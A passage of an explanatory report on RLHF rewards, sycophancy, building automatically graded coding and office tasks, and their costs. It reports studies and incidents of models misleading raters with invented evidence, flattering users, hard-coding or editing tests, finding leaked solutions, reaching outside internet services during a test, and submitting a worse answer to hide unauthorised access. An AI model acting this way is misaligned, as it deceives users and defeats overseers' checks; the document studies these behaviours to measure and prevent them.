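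Combining the reward model with tests gave the best results. An attempt that passed the tests received 1 plus the reward model's score, which lay between 0 and 1. A completed attempt that failed received only the score. Failed attempts could therefore receive different rewards, which eases the problem of sparse reward, but none could score higher than a success. The model trained this way solved 54.8% of the problems, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with the reward model alone brought quick improvement at first but then fell behind.

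Shum and colleagues labelled the attempts used to train this reward model by running tests to see which had succeeded, not by asking raters. Every label therefore came from a task for which somebody had already built an environment and a grader.

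## What quick ratings reward, and how to detect it

Reply A, the argument for a congestion charge, includes a figure for traffic speeds. A rater with two minutes can tell that the figure sounds plausible, but checking it would take a search and perhaps a look at how the city measures traffic. A rater who skips that check will give a plausible false figure as much credit as a true one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards:

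- **True correctness** is what the developer wants. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
- **Human judgement** is what one person decides in the time available.
- **The training reward** is an automatic stand-in for that person, usually a reward model.

The training reward is learned from human judgements, so it reproduces their mistakes. Reinforcement learning raises this reward in whatever way is easiest. When that is to give correct answers, the training reward, human approval and correctness all rise together, but when convincing wrong answers are easier to produce, human approval can rise while correctness stays flat.

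In many earlier cases of reward hacking, models got high automatic scores without fooling people. One summarising model, trained to score well on a word-overlap formula, wrote barely readable summaries that anyone could reject. Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary RLHF could also produce models that fool people, whose judgements are not used during training.

### Approval without correctness

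The researchers trained models of 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes each to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. At the reading speed in OpenAI's book study, a person could read about 700 tokens in that time, or a seventh of the passage. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the official tests, which numbered 34 on average.

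For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on public votes from Arena's site, then called Chatbot Arena. No large enough set of human judgements of programs existed, so they simulated one. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the simulated rater approved any program that passed the problem's two easiest official tests. Its decisions correlated with those of real raters at 0.59, nearly as closely as real raters' decisions correlated with one another (0.63). The shortage of human judgements of programs, compared with the plentiful votes on chat replies, fits the claim about price.

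Real people judged the outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated rater | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

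Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Once the model had been trained against the task-specific reward model, raters judging between two possible answers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing.

Rater carelessness doesn't explain the result. The researchers had dismissed applicants who did badly in a trial, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. They paid raters $3 for a correct judgement in the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task whether the model's answers came from before or after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs it wrote after RLHF than on those it wrote before.

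Errors in the outputs had become harder to spot. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards it defended one option throughout, often with invented evidence that looked relevant. Wrong programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up following the code and relied on their own tests. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

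The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often than wrong answers from models trained on the stand-ins. The training method was the same, so the imperfect reward probably caused the difference.

### Dispute over the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reading task had been close to impossible. The program cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the story at all. Under these conditions, a model can still learn to sound right even though it can't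 learn to answer correctly. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the original training, their model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions.

They then corrected the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, which required switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the story again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed around chance. Even then, the training reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the original result may also depend on the older model or its prompts.

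Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were intentional. They argued that real raters can't check a long article in a few minutes, and that many developers without large computing budgets cut their texts. Chandna and colleagues objected that the paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as standard practice.

The criticism doesn't refute all of the evidence. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three conditions and didn't repeat the part with human raters. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense code, but nobody has published a corrected version.

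So the reading result is better treated as evidence about what happens when neither the model nor the scorer can check an answer. It is a poor estimate of what RLHF does to a model that can see the evidence. In the corrected run, where the evidence was available, training against a learned reward model made answers more accurate.

### Confident tone and length

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked which qualities a single overall score captures. One group of online workers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, although most people presumably care more about a false answer than a badly formatted one.

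The raters were also missing most of the factual errors. In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, then compared the workers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples:

| Instruction to the model | Replies with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
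| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write with authority | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found in confident replies, but more than half as many as the researchers found in cautious ones. Cautious replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which partly explains their lower true error rate. But the workers ranked the three tones in the wrong order, so the most error-prone replies appeared the most accurate.

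Workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of replies for errors. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes, which is very little time to look up every claim in two replies.

Ratings of confidence and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This alone doesn't show that confidence causes high scores, because better answers may also sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more confident than other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the models differed in other ways.

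Length had a similar but weaker effect, raising scores until replies became repetitive. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. They attribute the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, most often by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

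Those models are long out of date, but later models had the same fault. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a 2026 paper, cites a 2025 test of seven model families in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rates for individual families ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

To find out whether ratings were responsible, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons for 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. Its predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and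 truthful replies also had an advantage.

The researchers then compared persuasive falsehoods with corrections, using 266 common misconceptions. A program generated 4,096 replies agreeing with each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. People rating without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

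In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. A reply should agree with a user who says something true, so a preference for agreement may be a preference for accuracy. The researchers used a language model to grade replies from three collections of human choices, and it matched human majority labels on 92% of test items.

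| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid raters | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena's visitors | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

In the remaining cases the two replies were equally agreeable. The preference was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. For false or unjustified claims about morals or relationships, Arena's visitors favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally like flattery. The results depend heavily on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge.

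### How a weak preference grows

A weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before reinforcement learning the model agrees with probability $p$. If training reaches the best possible balance between score and drift penalty, each reply's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its score and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The new probability of agreement is then

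$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the average over correcting ones. Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

Take $p = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and suppose that agreeing replies all score 0.1 more than correcting ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters then choose the agreeing reply 52.5% of the time, a preference that a casual look at the data would miss. Yet $m_1/m_0$ equals $e$, about 2.7, and the share of agreeing replies rises from 20% to 40%. With a difference of 0.3, or a 57% preference, it rises to 83%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so these figures are rough upper limits, but they show why a preference of a few percentage points shouldn't be assumed harmless.

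If raters instead slightly favour corrections, training makes corrections more common by the same formula. A model that already almost always corrects the user, with $p$ close to 0, changes little.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreeing with mistaken users or correcting them. For each question with a mistaken user, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies that is just large enough to stop agreement from rising, which would be 0.1 in the example above. They haven't tested this in a full training run, and it requires a program that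 can reliably detect agreement with a false belief, including one the user only implies.

Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and imitation had probably contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 finished models by placing a profile of the user before the question. AI raters can introduce sycophancy too. In a small experiment, the Meta researchers trained one model with judging instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, and another with instructions that played them down. The first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often.

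### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In an explanation published the following week, OpenAI partly blamed a reward that the update had added, which was based on free ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, had together weakened the main reward that was keeping sycophancy in check. Shapira and colleagues cite this account as consistent with their mechanism.

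OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the numbers were favourable. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy, and a trial that measures whether users like a model can't detect it.

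Chandna and colleagues stress that feedback from users differs from feedback from paid raters. A user who clicks a button is judging a reply about their own plans and beliefs. The Meta figures give this some support. As the claims became more consequential, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena's visitors but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among Anthropic's paid raters. Shapira and colleagues likewise conjecture that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, which would mean that user ratings, the cheapest kind, encourage flattery most.

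### Checks on raters and reward models

The most direct check is to include questions whose answers the developer already knows and count how often raters accept a wrong one. Doing this for outputs from before and after training shows whether rising approval reflects better answers. With 100 wrong answers from each version of the model, the margin of error on the change is at most about 14 percentage points, small enough to detect a rise as large as the 24 points in the reading task. At the rates Wen and colleagues paid, those 200 judgements would cost at most $600 for reading questions and $1,800 for programs.

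Experts working without a time limit can supply answers where none are known. At the book study's reading speed, one careful reading of a 5,000-token passage takes about 21 minutes, or $7 at $20 an hour. Three readers for each of 100 questions would cost about $2,100, not counting time spent discussing disagreements. Specialists cost more, but the total is still small beside a $500,000 rating contract.

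For length, a developer can add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of a reply in hundreds of words, and $\gamma$ is estimated from the comparisons. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, a reply 200 words longer than an equally good rival wins 60% of the time. Leaving out the length term when scoring new replies removes this advantage, along with any real benefit of the extra words. The same method works for headings, bullet points or confident phrasing, and Sharma and colleagues used an elaborate version of it to analyse 23 features. Having an AI model label 15,000 pairs might cost around $150 at the current price of less than a cent per comparison, though labelling many features would cost more.

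Reward models are cheaper to test than human raters. A developer can take a reply with a known error, have a model rewrite it once in a confident tone and once in a cautious tone, and see which version the reward model scores higher. The test with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies also needs only computing and a set of questions with known answers.

Looking inside the model has been less successful. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to try to detect bad output. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model, whose misleading behaviour had come from ordinary-looking rewards.

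### The case for trained raters

Quick ratings can reward substance over appearance. In the study of misconceptions, people mostly chose the truth, even against falsehoods selected from thousands of attempts. Hosking and colleagues found that Cohere's Command 52B, a commercial model, earned good scores even though its replies sounded less confident than its rivals' did.

Better instructions and better selection of raters also help. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that unclear instructions can introduce systematic bias, and describe a project that relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with experts. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had just checked replies for particular errors gave overall scores that reflected those errors more closely. A developer can therefore change what a rating rewards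 by asking raters to check for particular errors before they give a score.

That only works for errors a rater can find. The readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues were experienced, screened and paid more for correct answers, but three minutes still wasn't long enough to read the passage. More careful checking also costs more. Hosking and colleagues paid twice as much for an error check as for an overall score, and at $20 an hour, a three-minute judgement costs $1 while a full reading of the passage costs $7. Skipping this checking makes a comparison cheaper but also a worse measure of accuracy.

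## Building a long task that can be scored automatically

A rater has to read every new reply. Software tests can check a repair to the leap-year bug thousands of times for almost nothing, but someone first has to write the tests and assemble everything the model needs to attempt the repair. Most of the human work behind an automatic score therefore comes before the model's first attempt.

### From a bug to a task

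Suppose the booking program sets a renewal date exactly one year after each booking. A booking made on 29 February 2028 would renew on 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, so the program crashes. A company programmer later fixed this, so the repository's history contains both the bug and a solution.

The task builder freezes the repository at the commit, or saved version, just before the fix. The builder must also delete all later history, because a model that can read it can copy the solution. The builder then packs the code into a container, a sealed bundle with an operating system, the right version of the programming language and every library the program uses. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the container, so damage from one attempt can't affect the next. For this bug, the builder also needs a way to set the program's clock, since tests that ran in June would never trigger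 the crash.

The instruction should describe the problem without revealing the repair, but it has to state any behavior the tests require. A programmer could reasonably move the renewal to 28 February or 1 March. If the tests check for 28 February and the instruction doesn't mention it, a good repair may fail.

The tests have to fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, checks this automatically by running each task's tests before and after the original fix. It also requires each code change to come with tests and an adequate description of the problem. SWE-rebench started with 450,000 changes and ended with 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty.

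These checks show only that the tests can detect the original fix. Someone working from the instruction may still be unable to reach it. So a second programmer who hasn't seen the fix attempts the task, in what builders call a blind solve. If this programmer gets stuck, or writes a correct fix that the tests reject, the builder corrects the instruction or the tests.

Next, the builder runs a model on the task many times and reads the attempts, including the successful ones, because a high score may come from a loophole. After each correction, the builder runs the model again. A founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that guarding against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, which sells tasks and environments, described a similar routine in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Mercor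 runs the customer's model ten times on a task, scores the attempts, and has software and human reviewers check whether the scores match what the task was meant to reward.

### Copies of office software

Builders of coding tasks commonly make a separate environment for each task, because setting up a repository is relatively cheap. Office tasks need a copy of a spreadsheet program, a messaging system or a booking site for the model to work in. The copy is expensive to make, but it can serve hundreds of tasks. In a copy of Airbnb, one task might ask for the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and the grader would compare the model's answer with the correct listing.

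If the copy costs $E$, supports $n$ tasks, and each task costs $c$ to write and check, then

$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{E}{n} + c$$

Suppose a copy of a complex product costs $300,000 and each task costs another $500. The total cost per task is $1,500 with 300 tasks and $10,500 with 30. But tasks that share an environment offer less variety, as comparisons of a single novel do, because they all use the same software.

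Foody divides an office environment into apps, worlds and tasks. The apps are copies of products such as Google Workspace, and a world is the set of messages, documents and spreadsheets that a real project would contain. For one legal environment, lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on and outlined the accompanying emails and files. AI models helped write the contents. One task is to find the maximum liability of an oil-tanker company under a statute, and the answer depends on facts scattered through the files.

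The grader for this task is a rubric, a list of points that an accurate answer should contain. Rubrics are harder to write than tests for the leap-year bug. Foody's example is a slide deck, where whoever writes the rubric has to allow for perhaps ten good approaches and dozens of possible mistakes. When a model applies the rubric, its biases also affect the score.

A copy can be too poor to use. A researcher at an AI laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers use an AI model to write a website quickly, then deliver it full of bugs. A model trained on such a site may learn to work around faults that the real product doesn't have.

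### What tasks and environments cost

Barber and Denain published their interviews in early 2026. The table sets their figures beside others from the same year.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Several people interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| One task | $50 to $10,000 | Foody, at the Sequoia Capital event |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
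| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One person interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders interviewed by Barber and Denain |

Much of the price of a task is expert labour. In Foody's example, a task that takes ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. Exclusive rights cost more because the builder gives up other sales. A developer may still want them so that rivals can't train on the same tasks.

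Foody and the founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed have an obvious interest in high prices being normal. But a researcher at one of the newer laboratories, which buy environments, confirmed the range of $200 to $2,000. The $300,000 figure has less support because it comes from one person.

At these prices, $500,000 would buy 250 to 2,500 tasks. The same amount pays for 50,000 to 500,000 human comparisons, so one task costs as much as 20 to 2,000 comparisons.

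The cost gap narrows when a task is reused. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) describes a developer who uses a task five times and makes 64 attempts each time. That yields 320 scores, so a $2,000 task costs about $6 per score, which is within the current price range for a human comparison. This excludes the cost of computing, which the paper estimates at $2,400 per task.

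A comparison also helps train a reward model that can score replies to prompts no rater has seen, whereas the tests for the leap-year bug can score only repairs of that bug. A developer who wants a model to handle many kinds of work therefore needs many separate tasks, which keeps the total cost high even when each score is cheap.

Erdil and colleagues used the computing cost to argue that developers should pay more for tasks. If a task will use $2,400 of computing, it makes little sense to save money by choosing a $100 task that gives a poor signal. In August 2025, they predicted that leading developers would soon spend a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, builds expensive tasks and so benefits from this argument, but the prediction was reasonably close. Foody used $2,000 as an example of what a customer might pay for a legal task in 2026.

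Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. At $2,000 per task, that would buy 500,000 tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train an agent for ChatGPT. Even 200 copies at $20,000 each would cost $4 million.

Foody said some labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, those tasks would cost $100 million a month, but Foody gave the two numbers as separate examples, and the average price may be lower. At the same event, the host put Mercor's annual revenue rate at about $2 billion, up from $1 billion around four months earlier. That includes revenue from experts hired by the hour as well as from tasks.

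Quality control is the main bottleneck, and money doesn't remove it. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Supervisors have to keep contractors motivated, make sure they verify their tasks, and catch those who hand the work to a language model. Another founder's company earned less than it could have because it couldn't produce enough tasks of the required quality.

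Writing these tasks also takes unusual skills. Interviewees thought experience with the subject and with current models mattered more than training in machine learning. A lawyer who writes a task has to know what a correct answer looks like and have a sense of where a leading model is likely to go wrong.

Private code has become valuable because models are less likely to have seen it during pretraining. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups for their code repositories, which can become coding tasks.

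### Setting the difficulty

Training algorithms that compare a model's attempts at a task get no signal if the model always fails or always succeeds. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Foody prefers somewhat easier tasks, which the model solves once or twice in 16 attempts.

A pass rate of zero is hard to interpret. If a model's true pass rate is 1%, it will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, since $0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$. It would also fail them all if the task were impossible, perhaps because the builder forgot to install a library. A successful blind solve shows that the task can be done, so the builder can keep the task for a stronger model.

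Impossible tasks can cause security problems as well as waste computing. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case from cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, where a configuration error left the model with no legitimate way to finish. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that reached internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

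Developers also want tasks of mixed difficulty. One person suggested to Barber and Denain that a set might include tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. As training improves the model on the easier tasks, it starts to solve some that it couldn't solve before. Once the pass rate on a task reaches about 70%, the developer may drop it. Like comparisons, tasks therefore go out of date as the model improves, and the developer has to buy or build harder ones.

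A builder could make the leap-year bug task easier by naming the faulty function in the instruction, or harder by removing the error message or placing the bug in a larger program. After each change, somebody has to check that the instruction, the tests and the repair still match.

### Where automatic graders go wrong

A test suite and a rater's judgement are both stand-ins for what the developer wants, but they have different weaknesses. The table shows how four repairs would do on two sets of tests. The weak tests check only that the program doesn't crash on 29 February 2028. The strict tests also try 29 February 2032 and check that the program saves the booking with a renewal date of 28 February.

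| Repair | Reasonable? | Weak tests | Strict tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renews on 28 February | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Renews on 1 March | Yes, if the instruction gives no date | Pass | Fail |
| Adds a special rule for 29 February 2028 only | No | Pass | Fail |
| Hides the error and loses the booking | No | Pass | Fail |

The weak tests accept two bad repairs. The strict tests reject both, but they also reject a reasonable repair if the instruction doesn't specify the date. Adding tests therefore makes a grader stricter without always making it more accurate.

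The special rule for 2028 is an example of hard-coding, in which the model writes an answer for the known test instead of solving the general problem. A model with access to the test files may edit them instead. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) built programming tasks that made both kinds of cheating easy, then compared three ways to detect it: tests hidden from the model, a check for edited test files, and a language model as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. That result is a problem for builders who rely on hidden tests alone, though it may not carry over to programs much larger than the short problems in the study.

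A model can also find the answer instead of working it out. Evaluators at NIST, the US government's standards agency, use the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the realistic situation the task imitates, such as a solution published on the web. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that 22 models passed 23 cybersecurity tasks 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

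Loopholes matter more in training than in an exam, because training makes successful behaviour more common. Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly in 2% of attempts and exploits a loophole in another 1%. A third of its successes are cheats, and the algorithm reinforces them along with the honest ones. If the loophole is easier to use reliably than the honest method, its share of successes will grow.

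Simple precautions can prevent much of this cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that required tools and contained natural shortcuts. A model could skip a check, infer the answer from information stored near the task, or tamper with the functions that measured its performance. Basic changes to the environments reduced the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

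However, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training against cheating works mainly when the model can find an honest solution. If so, the long tasks that give an improving model the most useful signal are also the ones where cheating can most easily distort its scores.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants loopholes in the tasks on purpose. A program can detect when a model uses one, so nobody has to read the whole attempt or trust a judging model's opinion of it. This method measures a model's tendency to cheat, but it can't find loopholes a builder left by accident.

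Writing confidently or agreeing with the user doesn't affect the results of the leap-year tests. A well-made test also gives the same program the same result every time, while two raters may disagree about a reply. But any mistake in the test also recurs every time. A rater who saw that the model had deleted the failing tests would probably object even without a rule against it, but an automatic grader would catch this only if its author had anticipated it.

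Errors in a grader are easier to correct than errors in human ratings once somebody notices them. The builder can add the test for 2032, and it will apply to every later attempt, so part of the task's high initial price pays for corrections that the developer doesn't have to buy again. Improving human ratings means retraining people or giving them more time for each judgement, and even careful people will still make some mistakes.

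### Cheating by current models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. The figures here for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

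| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same 4.1% average as Fable 5.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

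The differences between the highest and lowest rates are far too large to be due to chance. Since the leading developers all train on automatic scores, the low rates suggest that such training doesn't inevitably produce a model that cheats often. But Thaman's harder tasks suggest that a model with a low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios might still cheat when it can't find an honest solution.

Cheating rates also depend on what the agent reads about the scoring. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents from six leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing other agents' work, 33% cheated.

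### Learning what the grader rewards

Counting instances of cheating can miss a model that has learned to aim for the grader's score. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's intentions. In a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart.

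The researchers took versions of o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

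| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's choice depended almost entirely on what it had read about the grader. It already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading the documents, so the result doesn't show that they made it less honest. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed its behaviour greatly. The early version's behaviour depended much less on what the documents said about the grader.

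In 14 sets of coding tasks, the researchers also tested smaller matters, such as whether programs used single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more often with the grader against users and developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The released o3 had further training that these versions lacked, so the percentages don't describe the product people used.

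A second experiment links this behaviour to faulty graders. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose parameters are public, with a version that had learned to cheat on tests. Changing what the models had read about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86. A loophole in a training task may therefore make a model more responsive to whatever it has learned about how graders work, including on tasks with no loophole.

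Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A check that flagged only perfect scores would have missed the cheating.

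## Running long attempts and learning from rare successes

A developer who has bought a task still pays each time a model attempts it. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated this running cost for a long software task. They valued computing at the price customers paid for Grok 4, a leading model at the time, because a developer who uses processors for training gives up the chance to sell that time. The price was $15 per million tokens of output. Attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made of real software bugs, averaged about 20,000 tokens. Newer training tasks already took around 100,000, and attempts were growing about fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens before long. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run would then cost

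$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

per task. Developers reuse tasks in experiments and in later models, and five uses bring the total to $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues' company, Mechanize, sells tasks, so their estimate needs checking. One input is too high: they took the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 16 outputs per question. Using 16 would reduce the cost to $120 per run, or $600 for five runs. A developer may still choose 64, since the right number depends on how often the model succeeds.

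The cost per attempt is also disputed. One critic put a long attempt at $0.10 to $1, rather than $7.50, because developers pay perhaps a third of what they charge customers and many training tasks are much shorter than 500,000 tokens. But attempts at the hardest software tasks often run into millions of tokens.

| Assumptions | Cost per attempt | Attempts per run | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
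| Erdil and colleagues, lengths in August 2025 | $1.50 | 64 | $96 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, projected lengths | $7.50 | 64 | $480 | $2,400 |
| Projected lengths, 16 attempts | $7.50 | 16 | $120 | $600 |
| Critic's cost per attempt | $0.10 to $1 | 64 | $6 to $64 | $32 to $320 |

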